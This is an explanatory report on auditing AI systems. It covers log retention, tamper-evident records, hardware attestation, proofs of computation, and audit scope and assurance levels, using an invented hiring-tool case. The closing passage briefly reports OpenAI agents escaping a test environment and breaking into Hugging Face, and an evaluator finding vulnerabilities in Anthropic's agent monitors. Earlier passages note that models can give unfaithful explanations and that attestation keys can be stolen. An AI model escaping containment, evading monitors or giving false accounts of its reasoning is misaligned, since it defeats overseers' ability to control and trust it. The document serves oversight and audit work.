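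*Article 18*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider, here the software firm, to keep certain documents available to national authorities for ten years after it puts the system on the market. These are the technical documentation, the quality-management documentation, the declaration that the system conforms to the law, and records of any decisions issued or changes approved by outside certification bodies. The list does not include weights or training data. Each EU country must decide how the documents stay available if the provider goes bankrupt.

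Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* describes the provider's duty to keep logs under its control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the same minimum for deployers, again only for logs under their control. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Article 26 also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities, so several organisations should hold a copy of a serious incident report.

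The employer in the case kept its log for six months and then deleted it, three months before the applicant complained. The technical documentation will be available for years, so an examiner can still study how the software firm designed the tool, but the log entry that would have shown her score and the model version is gone.

The employer did not necessarily comply, since six months is only a minimum. Rejected applicants can take longer than that to learn how a company screened them, find advice and complain, so the employer would have some trouble arguing that six months was appropriate for a hiring tool. No court has decided the question, because the duty has not yet taken effect. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years.

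EU law also allows more time for imposing fines than it may require for keeping logs. The amendment gives the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, five years from an infringement to fine an operator it supervises. If six months was an appropriate retention period, the operator could lawfully have deleted the relevant logs four and a half years before that deadline. The AI Office can order such operators to retain data and documents, but the order helps only if it arrives before the deletion.

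The words "under their control" may also cause problems. If the tool runs on the software firm's account with the cloud company, the employer may control no logs at all, and each organisation may assume that another is keeping them. IAPP reports that most mid-sized companies have a retention policy but often cannot prove that it covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

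### What no later search can recover

Even if the employer had kept the log, some of what the applicant wants to know might never have been recorded. If a manager raised the pass mark for one afternoon and the software did not log changes to settings, the log would show her score and her rejection but not the change that caused the rejection.

Reasoning is also easy to lose. Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but a tool may store only the score. If an examiner asks the model why it gave a score nine months ago, it will generate a new explanation with no memory of the event. Morgan therefore recommends saving explanations at the moment of decision.

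Saved explanations also need caution, because a model can give a reason that played no part in its answer. Ozturk and Aydiner cite research by Wallat and colleagues, who found that in some settings up to 57% of the citations given by document-retrieval systems were unfaithful, meaning the model attached the source afterwards instead of relying on it. A stored explanation is better evidence of what the model wrote at the time than of why the applicant got a low score.

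Even with the original model, settings and application, a rerun may not give the original score. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Engineers can switch this off, but the output may still vary. Ozturk and Aydiner cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The company traced most such variation to the way servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch can change the order of the arithmetic, and therefore the rounding. Software that removed this dependence made all 1,000 answers identical but ran more slowly.

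Reruns can still help an examiner judge whether chance decided the outcome. Suppose the pass mark was 45 and the applicant scored 41. If 100 reruns all give scores between 39 and 43, chance probably did not decide the outcome. If the scores range from 36 to 52, she might have passed on another run. That spread would support a complaint about the tool's reliability, but only the original log could confirm the score she got.

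### Restoring evidence after an update

Most audits happen after the system has changed, so an organisation needs to know whether its old evidence still holds after an update. Ozturk and Aydiner define two tests for this. Both start from a set of past outputs, each with a record of the documents it was based on.

In the restoration test, a reviewer tries to retrieve those exact documents using only the recorded identifiers. The test passes if every document is the recorded version and matches its hash, a short code computed from its contents. A newer document under the same name counts as a failure. In the re-derivation test, the reviewer reruns the old selection process with the original document collection, index and settings, and checks whether it picks the same documents. The reviewer runs both tests immediately after the system produces the outputs and again after a controlled update.

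The score in each test is the number of successes divided by all the cases selected, including those that nobody could assess. Suppose a reviewer selects 200 old outputs, restores the evidence for 150, fails to restore it for 30, and cannot assess 20 because their records lack a version number. The restoration rate is 150/200, or 75%. Leaving out those 20 would raise it to 83% and reward the organisation for poor records.

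Ozturk and Aydiner have not yet run either test. Their paper gives the method and reports several separate experiments, but it does not measure a restoration rate before or after an update. The closest result comes from one record in their live system, which passed one of six checks and failed three. The checking program could not measure the other two. They also confirmed that 7,230 stored passages matched their hashes, which shows only that the stored text was consistent when they checked it.

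Some of their other negative results involve the same problem. In one experiment, the system found text containing the right answer for 221 of 250 questions, but in 118 of those cases it cut the text out before the model received it. A repair kept the text in all 221 cases, but before that, a log of the documents found would have overstated what the model received. Similarly, a screening tool could cut off the last page of a long CV and still log the CV as an input.

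An automatic score meant to show how well evidence supported a claim also did badly. It measured shared words, and it gave contradicted claims a higher average than supported ones (0.890 against 0.780) because changing one date or number leaves most of the words in place. Changing the model's weights to supply knowledge produced no correct answers to 15 questions. Ozturk founded the company that develops the system and Aydiner advises it, and nobody outside has replicated the results. Their candour about the failures makes the paper more useful than most descriptions of record-keeping products, but it does little to show that anyone can yet restore old evidence reliably.

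### Retired models

The software firm can save its own instructions and settings, but it may have no copy of the model. If it uses the model through the developer's online service, the developer can withdraw that version, and the firm can then no longer rerun it. A firm that builds on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can keep the files.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so a retired model could still be examined later. However, the commitment is voluntary, and it does not give outside examiners access or require Anthropic's customers to save the instructions they used. It would also lapse if the company failed, which is one of the situations where records matter most.

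A firm that cannot keep a model can record more of its behaviour before the developer withdraws it. The software firm might save the old version's scores for the last quarter's applications, with and without career breaks, so that an examiner could still check that claim after the model was gone. But the firm has to guess the questions in advance. If the next complaint concerned foreign qualifications, the saved scores would help little.

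### Privacy and the duty to delete

There are also good reasons to delete records. Job applications contain names, work histories and sometimes details of illness or family life. Applicants who never complain gain little from having this information stored for years, and a thief or a careless employee could expose it. Logs also collect secrets by accident. Khan and Kumar K S found text resembling passwords or access keys in 1,326 records across 16 of their 45 sessions.

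EU data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. The right has exceptions, including for data needed in legal claims. Once the applicant complains, the employer therefore has a strong reason to stop deleting her records. It would be much harder to justify storing every application for ten years in case someone complains.

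The two duties conflicted in the copyright lawsuits that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them. The publishers argued that some of those chats might contain copies of their articles, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete, but not those of enterprise and education customers. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to override the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the case. A district judge upheld the order in June.

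The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and keep preserving chats from accounts the publishers had flagged. In later rulings, the court required it to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

Deleting the chats could have destroyed evidence, but very few of those preserved can have been relevant to the dispute. The eventual use of a de-identified sample suggests that narrower retention would have been enough if someone had designed it before the lawsuit.

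A narrower option is to record events without their content. Khan and Kumar K S built a log that records only what kind of event happened, when, and whether it succeeded, leaving out messages, commands and outputs. It took up 20% of the space of the raw logs and contained none of their secrets. An employer could keep a log like that for years with much less risk to applicants. An examiner could use it to confirm the score and the model version, but would need the application itself to test whether the career break made a difference.

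Deletion is hard to prove. Ozturk and Aydiner point out that removing data from the part of a system that serves users does not show that it has gone from every backup and copy. To prove that it has deleted a job application, an employer would have to show that no copy remains anywhere.

### A retention schedule for the case

In the illustrative schedule below, only the ten-year period for technical documentation is an EU legal minimum. An employer would have to adjust the other periods to the local time limits for discrimination claims.

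| Record | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Software firm | 10 years after the tool goes on the market |
| Training-data manifests | Developer and software firm | As long as anyone keeps the model |
| Frozen model, instructions and settings | Developer and software firm | 3 years after the version's last use |
| Test transcripts | Whoever ran the test | 3 years after anyone last relied on the result |
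| Approvals and exceptions | Software firm and employer | 10 years |
| Log without content: time, application number, version, settings, score, reviewer's action | Employer | 3 years |
| Applications and full outputs | Employer | 12 months, or until any complaint is settled |
| Incident reports | Software firm and employer | 10 years |

Under this schedule, the applicant's application and log entry would both still exist when she complained at nine months. The employer would then suspend deletion of her records and those of the other applicants for the same job, since an examiner can't judge whether the tool treated her differently without seeing how it treated them.

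The longer retention period for the log without content would mainly help applicants who complain even later. After two years, the employer could still confirm the score and version, but the application would be available only if the applicant had kept her own copy. That is a real loss, but avoiding it would mean storing thousands of other people's applications for as long as the log.

Someone should also check that the schedule works. Ozturk and Aydiner suggest that buyers ask a vendor to restore the evidence behind an output produced before the system's latest update. The employer could make this test a condition of buying the tool, then repeat it each year with a randomly chosen rejection.

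## Proving that records are unaltered and match the running system

Suppose the employer followed that schedule and can produce the applicant's log entry, which gives her score as 41, the pass mark as 45 and the tool's version as 5 (invented figures). The employer has controlled the log since she complained. An examiner therefore needs to know whether anyone has changed the entry, and whether version 5 is the software that scored her.

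### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A hash, the short code that can confirm a restored document, is usually 32 bytes long, however large the file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. For the hash functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If an examiner keeps a hash of a log entry computed in March and gets the same hash from the entry in December, the entry is unchanged.

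A hash can show that a record is unaltered only if the person who might alter the record cannot also replace the hash. If the employer keeps both in one database, a manager can change a score from 47 to 41 and replace the hash with a new one. Short records also need a random value mixed in before hashing. Without it, anyone with the hash of a whole-number score from 0 to 100 could find the score by hashing all 101 possibilities.

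A digital signature ties a hash to whoever holds a secret key. The software firm's server hashes the entry and signs the hash with the key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone without the secret key has changed the entry. But the firm has that key, so it could write a new entry today, date it March and sign it.

A trusted timestamp protects against backdating. The firm sends the hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs the two together without seeing the record. This proves that the entry existed by that time, so nobody wrote it in response to the complaint. It does not prove that there was only one entry. On the day of the rejection, a dishonest firm could timestamp one entry with a score of 41 and another with 47, and later produce whichever suited it.

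### Merkle trees and an outside witness

To rule out that trick, the firm has to commit to its whole log at once, which it can do with a Merkle tree. The firm hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until a single hash remains, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root. The firm regularly sends the latest root to an outside witness, for example every night, and the witness keeps it.

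Suppose the log has 1,048,576 (2^20) entries. To prove that the applicant's entry is among them, the firm gives the examiner the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The examiner hashes the entry together with its neighbour, combines the result with its neighbour at the next level, and continues up to the root, which the examiner compares with the witness's copy. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below, so this takes 20 steps. The proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, and doubling the log would add only one more hash. The examiner doesn't have to see any other applicant's entry.

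The witness should ask for a consistency proof with each new root. This proof, another short list of hashes, shows that the new log contains everything in the old one, unchanged and in the same order, with any additions at the end. Without a witness, the firm could keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to a regulator. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) takes this design from certificate transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

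The applicant could act as a witness herself. If her rejection email had included a hash of her log entry, she could have proved any later change to the entry. The employer could also keep a hash of each application after deleting the application. If someone complained two years later and still had a copy, an examiner could confirm that the copy matched the deleted application.

### Hardware attestation

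All these methods protect an entry once the firm has logged it. They don't show that version 5 produced the score, because a server can sign an invented score as easily as a real one. Hardware attestation is meant to provide that evidence.

The tool runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware isolates and, in many designs, encrypts. As the software loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement. It signs the measurement with an attestation key derived from a secret in the machine, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains. The examiner checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the measurement matches the version the auditor tested. If the software also signs each score with a key that exists only inside the environment, nobody can pass off a score produced elsewhere as the tool's.

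The protected environments used for attestation can now run AI models with little loss of speed. For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the same workloads on the same machine with the protection on and off. The protection reduced throughput by about 1–3% when running a well-configured model, including one with 229 billion parameters. It reduced throughput by 10–13% when training on eight GPUs, because the GPUs have to encrypt everything they send each other. With poor configurations, the loss was 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the attestation step itself or the time to start a protected machine, or test whether the protection withstands an attack.

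The main weakness of hardware attestation is physical access. *πCreds* (2026) reports that attackers can extract attestation keys by tapping the connection to a computer's memory, and that this "completely invalidates" the guarantee. Someone with a stolen key can sign a measurement of software that never ran. Hardware vendors do not promise to resist such attacks. Neither does *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting to properties of large models, which also assumes that the processor and GPU work as described. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a trend towards protected hardware with very low overhead, even where that means giving up resistance to physical attack.

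How much this matters depends on whether the organisation that controls the machines has a motive to forge evidence. In the applicant's case, the cloud company controls the machines but has little reason to forge evidence for a customer of one of its customers, so an attestation would be fairly convincing. It would be less convincing from a developer that ran its own data centre and wanted to prove its own safety claims. *TEE Anchor* proposes having organisations endorse machines to mitigate physical attacks, so the examiner would have to trust the organisation as well as the chip.

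The measurement also has to cover the right components. It normally describes the software at launch, but a model's weights and settings may load later. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) addresses the case where someone swaps the model file after it is checked but before the model runs. It proposes checking and running the model on the same GPU. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety filters that shipped with most of its rules unloaded and gave no warning. An attestation of the package would not by itself have caught that.

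Attestation can also let an operator show later that the model in use is the one the auditor examined. *Attestable Audits* (2025) does this by running a test inside a protected environment and tying the result to the exact model tested. Its example is a self-driving car company in court after an accident, but the software firm has the same problem with its bias test. The prototype was slow, and the paper estimated that a version on suitable GPUs would still have an overhead of about five times. Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest that the hardware protection need not cause most of this overhead.

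### Proofs of the computation

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model turned a particular input into a particular output, without anyone having to trust a chip manufacturer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual steps. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing them later. It then rewrites the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers, keeping only the remainders after division by a large prime.

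Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and every entry in a matrix product is a sum. The provider proves that these sums are correct with a method called sumcheck. In each round, the checker sends a random number, the provider answers with a short polynomial, and the number of terms left to check halves. A sum of 1,048,576 terms therefore takes 20 rounds, and the random numbers make it extremely unlikely that a provider with a wrong sum would pass them all. For functions that are hard to write as simple equations, the provider proves that each pair of input and output values appears in a table fixed beforehand.

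A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the weights or other private data except that the claim is true. Checking such a proof takes seconds at most in many systems, but making one takes a lot of computation because the provider has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation.

The largest models whose outputs can be proved have grown quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that needs 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token (a word or part of a word) than zkLLM, a system from 2024. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which has proved outputs of a model with 400.7 billion parameters. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove a model's score on a test instead of a single answer. The figures below come from different hardware and settings, so they are only roughly comparable.

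| System | Largest model | What it proves | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | About 13 minutes on one GPU | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable | 32 billion | A whole sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU, about 6.4 cents | Solberg |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | By default, the one token that follows a passage of 1,024 | About 111 tokens a second on one GPU, in batches of 24 | Solberg |
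| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | The score on a 512-token test, main operations only | 131 seconds on one GPU | Liang and colleagues |

If each application came to 4,096 tokens, proving all 12,000 of the quarter's scores at Sable's price would cost about $770 and occupy one GPU for 13 days. That is affordable for hiring, but proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens without a proof. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve's proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times what an ordinary deployment takes to read the same text.

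Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system suits open-weight models, or auditors whom the developer trusts. Each proof for the 32-billion-parameter model is about 141 megabytes. FlashProve hides the weights and its proofs are about 19 megabytes, but its default proof covers only one token. That might nearly be enough for a screening tool that outputs a single score, if the application and instructions fit into 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

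A more serious problem is that these systems prove calculations made by a modified version of the model. Providers normally run models with floating-point numbers, which the hardware rounds at each step, while the proofs cover a version rewritten in whole numbers. Sable's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model picked the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. If the software firm ran the original but proved the whole-number version, the proof would be valid but would cover a different calculation from the one that produced the applicant's score. To avoid this, the firm would have to run the whole-number version for its customers too. That version gives exactly the same answer every time, so an examiner with the weights could rerun the application nine months later and get the same score, without needing a proof.

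Song tries to prove the floating-point calculation directly by checking random samples. At the default setting, a provider that got half the calculation wrong would pass 105 random checks with probability 0.5^105. Even with 2^64 attempts, its chance of passing would be less than one in a trillion. But a provider that got slightly less than half wrong is within the permitted limit and passes every time. Lowering the limit to 10% raises the number of samples across three groups of checks from 315 to 2,073, and takes about 6.6 times as much work to prove. Song designed the default to catch wholesale cheating, such as sending a customer's request to a cheaper model. It would be a poor guarantee for an individual applicant, whose score might depend on a few tokens.

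In Liang and colleagues' audit method, the developer first commits to its weights. The auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets. This prevents the developer from tuning the model to the questions, without showing the auditor the weights. The method can handle a simple fairness measure, such as the difference between the model's average errors on two sets of texts. Someone would still have to show that the tool ran the committed model for the result to help the applicant.

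### Testing which model answered

Providers that offer neither attestations nor proofs still leave evidence in their models' answers. A provider might advertise one model but send a tenth of the requests to a cheaper one. An examiner who has the advertised model's weights can measure how likely that model would have been to write each answer.

*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) does this. For each token, the examiner takes its surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it) and subtracts the model's expected surprisal at that point. The sum of these differences over the whole answer, divided by its standard deviation, gives a score, z. Honest answers should have a z of around 0, and if z followed a normal distribution exactly, only about one in 740 would have a z above 3. The test counts the answers with a z above 3.

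Honest providers also differ in ways they rarely document, such as how much randomness they allow. The test therefore first finds the randomness setting at which the whole batch looks most typical, then compares the count with a threshold calibrated on 16–19 legitimate configurations.

One audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in API charges. Across 26 honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a provider replaced 10% of answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings, and the median was 99%. In one combination, the test never detected replacement at that rate. The substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform, and the test detected it only 7% of the time even when it supplied 25% of the answers.

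Earlier tests had more trouble with occasional substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that one of them did no better than chance when a provider replaced 20% of answers, and that differences in serving software could produce false results. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed for such a provider and recommends questions that look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider cannot spot the audit and route it to the right model. In *API-TAIL*'s comparison, an adapted version of that test caught none of the cases where 10% of answers were substituted.

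These tests work on batches of outputs, so they cannot show which model handled the applicant's own application. They also need text, so an examiner can measure almost nothing if the tool outputs only a number such as "41". If the tool writes a paragraph of reasons and the firm keeps it, an examiner could probably run the test on last quarter's stored answers, as long as someone has also kept the right model weights.

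### The rebuild problem

Matching the running model to the audited one does not show how the developer made the model. For some ordinary software, outsiders can check how a program was made by compiling the published source code in the same environment and comparing hashes. If the build is reproducible, the result should be identical bit for bit, and a mismatch shows that someone tampered with the program or with the machine that built it.

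This fails for trained models. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that two training runs with the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. As with reruns of a finished model, the order of the arithmetic can vary, which can change the rounding. For example, in standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different answer from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Even a difference this small alters the next update to the weights, and the changes compound over millions of steps.

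An outsider who retrains the model and gets a different hash therefore cannot tell whether the developer was honest or someone planted a hidden behaviour during training. The hash of the original weights still shows whether a file is the one the developer released, but not how the developer produced it.

Cesarano and Monperrus call training inherently non-reproducible, which is a little too strong. Xia and colleagues cite research that removes hardware variation so that several parties can repeat a calculation and settle disputes over it. But the developer would have to set up training this way from the start, and the method would not help an examiner check a model trained in the usual way.

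Provenance records offer a weaker substitute. They describe the data, code, settings and machines used to produce a model, and people or systems involved in the training sign them. SLSA and in-toto, two frameworks for such records in ordinary software, can show that nobody has changed a record since it was signed, but the examiner still has to trust the signer. Training machines under an attacker's control would produce valid signatures for a poisoned model. Cesarano and Monperrus also point out that nobody can regenerate this history by repeating the training, so a developer who fails to make a record at the time cannot recreate it later.

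The best approach at present may be to reduce how much depends on trust. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest separating training from the steps that give identical results when repeated. In the applicant's case, an examiner could repeat the software firm's filtering of past hiring decisions and its conversion of the finished model into a smaller format, comparing hashes after each step. The examiner would then need to rely on a signed record only for the training step in between.

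Cryptographic proofs can cover some training too. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take roughly one and a half to three days. This is feasible for a small adjustment by the software firm, but not for the developer's original training run.

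### Grading evidence by who could have altered it

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could have altered or invented it without being detected. They also grade auditors on separate scales.

| Grade | Typical evidence | Who could still falsify it undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account of what it did | The system itself, or anyone who runs it |
| 1 | An ordinary log that the provider controls | The operator, the host or the provider |
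| 2 | Signed entries in a Merkle log with an outside witness | The provider, by inventing an entry before logging it |
| 3 | Entries made under hardware attestation or with a cryptographic proof | Someone who has broken the protected hardware or its keys |

The overall grade is the lowest grade of any record the conclusion depends on. If an attested model produced the score but an ordinary database links that score to the applicant, the evidence is grade 1.

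Grade 3 combines hardware attestations, which a stolen attestation key undermines, with cryptographic proofs, which do not depend on any such key. Ghanem and Al-Bander list proofs as an option for when the technology matures. They judge that it is not ready for the largest models, though FlashProve suggests this is changing.

Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the logs required by Article 12 of the EU AI Act do not have to be tamper-evident. An employer could therefore satisfy Article 12 with grade 1 evidence, which it could rewrite after a complaint.

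Grade 2 would probably be enough for the applicant. When the tool rejected her, she was one of thousands of applicants and nobody knew she would complain, so the employer had no particular reason to invent an entry about her. It gained a motive nine months later, by which time the witness would already have had the root. A developer that reports its own safety tests has a motive from the beginning and could invent a result before logging it, so grade 3 is much more useful there. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model is consistent with this, since none of the four faults it covers requires grade 3, but invented records would.

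### Integrity is not coverage

A record can be grade 3 and still describe only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with measurements by Certisyn, a verification infrastructure company, of its own register of 3,413 public web addresses. Certisyn had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 cases the software stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its reading limit. In the other eight, the limit cut off compressed data, which then expanded beyond that size.

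A hash of such a partial page is correct, but it is evidence only about the beginning of the page, even if the company signs it, timestamps it and puts it in a witnessed log. If someone later changed the end of the page, the hash would stay the same.

Certisyn also found 298 pages that had changed between visits, and 294 of them had the same length as before. A check that compared only lengths would have missed almost 99% of these changes. This is a somewhat different problem, because the hashes did detect the changes. An intact record of the wrong property (here, the length) can be nearly useless. The figures come from one company's web pages and don't show how often AI logs have similar faults.

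Ghanem and Al-Bander's remedy, which they take from Certisyn's report, is to attach a declared-scope statement to every record that supports a conclusion. It has three parts: whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what was left out and why. For the employer's log, it might read like this (with invented figures):

- Completed: yes, for every day from 1 January to 31 March.
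- Population: all 12,000 applications that the tool scored for the employer.
- Exclusions: 340 applications from recruitment agencies, because another system logs them, and 15 that the tool failed to score because of a timeout.

The examiner can use the statement to decide where to look next. If the applicant came through an agency, her absence from the log is not evidence of anything. Where a record has no such statement, Ghanem and Al-Bander allow conclusions only about the part that someone observed, whatever the record's grade. They keep scope separate from the grades because the two vary independently. For example, someone may have altered a complete log, or a chip may have attested to a partial one.

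The employer could get the scope statement wrong or lie in it. Ghanem and Al-Bander would have outsiders work out the exclusions again from the stated population. An examiner could also compare the 12,000 entries with the number of applications the employer's website received.

### What the strongest proof leaves open

Even with grade 3 evidence and an accurate scope statement, the employer may have treated the applicant unfairly. A proof takes the model's input as given. If the software that reads CVs recorded five years of experience as one, the proof would confirm that the model had correctly scored someone with one year of experience. Song says the system does not guarantee that information from outside tools is true. A signature on that information would show who supplied it, but not whether it was right.

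A Merkle tree can show that nobody has removed an entry from the log, but not that the log records every event. A recruiter might score the same application twice and log only the lower result, or a manager might tell the team by telephone to ignore everyone near the pass mark. Giving applicants numbered receipts would help expose missing applications, but not the telephone call.

The rule may also have been wrong from the start. Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that attestation shows which code and settings ran, not that they behaved correctly. Suppose the software firm had instructed the model to deduct ten points for a career break, so the applicant got 41 instead of a passing 51. A flawless proof would show only that the tool followed its instructions.

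## Setting the scope and the access an audit needs

The scope of an audit is the set of systems, versions, dates and procedures the auditor examines. Access is what the auditor may see and do within that scope. The auditor should settle both before testing anything, because a badly chosen scope can produce a conclusion that is true but misleading. For example, if a software firm offers the auditor only the version of its tool it sells to banks, an accurate report on that version may reassure an employer that uses a different version.

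### Four errors of scope

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part of a company as if it covered the whole. It describes four such errors at AI developers, all of which could also occur in the applicant's case.

"Portfolio blindness" means auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer usually runs many others, such as research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The bank version of the screening tool is an example. To avoid this error, the auditor can ask for a list of every version in use and choose which to audit.

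"Configuration drift" means the system changes after the audit, or the auditor tested a setup that nobody used. The model may stay the same while someone changes its instructions, filters, document sources or tools. OpenAI notes that the "harness", the setup around a model that lets it use tools and keep track of information, can change how well the system performs.

Findings also go out of date at different speeds. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate findings about a model's behaviour as the quickest to lose their value, followed by those about logging and access controls, then those about governance. For example, a finding about who approves new versions of the screening tool might hold for a year, but a measured pass rate might hold only until the next update.

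Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help with them when software links many small steps together. Fairness can fail in the same way. In an invented example, the tool filters applications and then scores the rest. Women pass the filter at 90% of the men's rate and the scoring at 88%, so each stage meets a minimum of 80%. Over both stages, women pass at 0.90 × 0.88, or about 79%, of the men's rate, so the tool as a whole fails. An auditor who tested the stages only separately would miss this failure.

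The fourth error, "boundary mismatch", is checking the security of the product while the company's secrets are exposed. A developer may protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly. A thief who copied the weights could then run the model without the service's safeguards. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading developers. The software firm might similarly secure its website for recruiters but keep the pass marks in a shared folder that any employee can edit.

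*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends examining the company as a whole, including its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. That makes sense for a developer that claims to keep catastrophic risk low, since the risk could come from any of these. The applicant's auditor doesn't need to examine the employer's whole business, but the scope should include the full route her application took, from the software that read her CV to the recruiter, who may not have opened it.

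### AI Assurance Levels

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* indicate how much confidence an audit of a leading developer can support. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Access | Example conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
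| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training logs; detailed safety documents; staff interviews | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All internals of all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware |
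| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout; tests of the hardware; inspections at short notice | The company has kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade detection; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mostly on evidence gathered directly but still assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-3 audit should uncover most concealment. AAL-4 is for parties that expect cheating, such as the United States and China if they agreed on safety standards and wanted to check each other's compliance.

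*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It calls its cost estimates very uncertain.

Many of its authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions. These organisations would probably get more work if developers adopted the levels, which is a reason for some caution about the recommendations. It is less of a reason to doubt the reported blind spots, since auditors gain little by publicising what they could miss.

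### Embedded evaluators

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* forecast that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. It suggested AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Since then, the main development has been embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer with some of the access employees have.

Developers had already begun to give outsiders access to their internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the unedited reasoning those models write before they answer.

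Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe the first two embedded assessments. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The second assessment followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that the second assessment had only three researchers, who were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query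 the main model involved.

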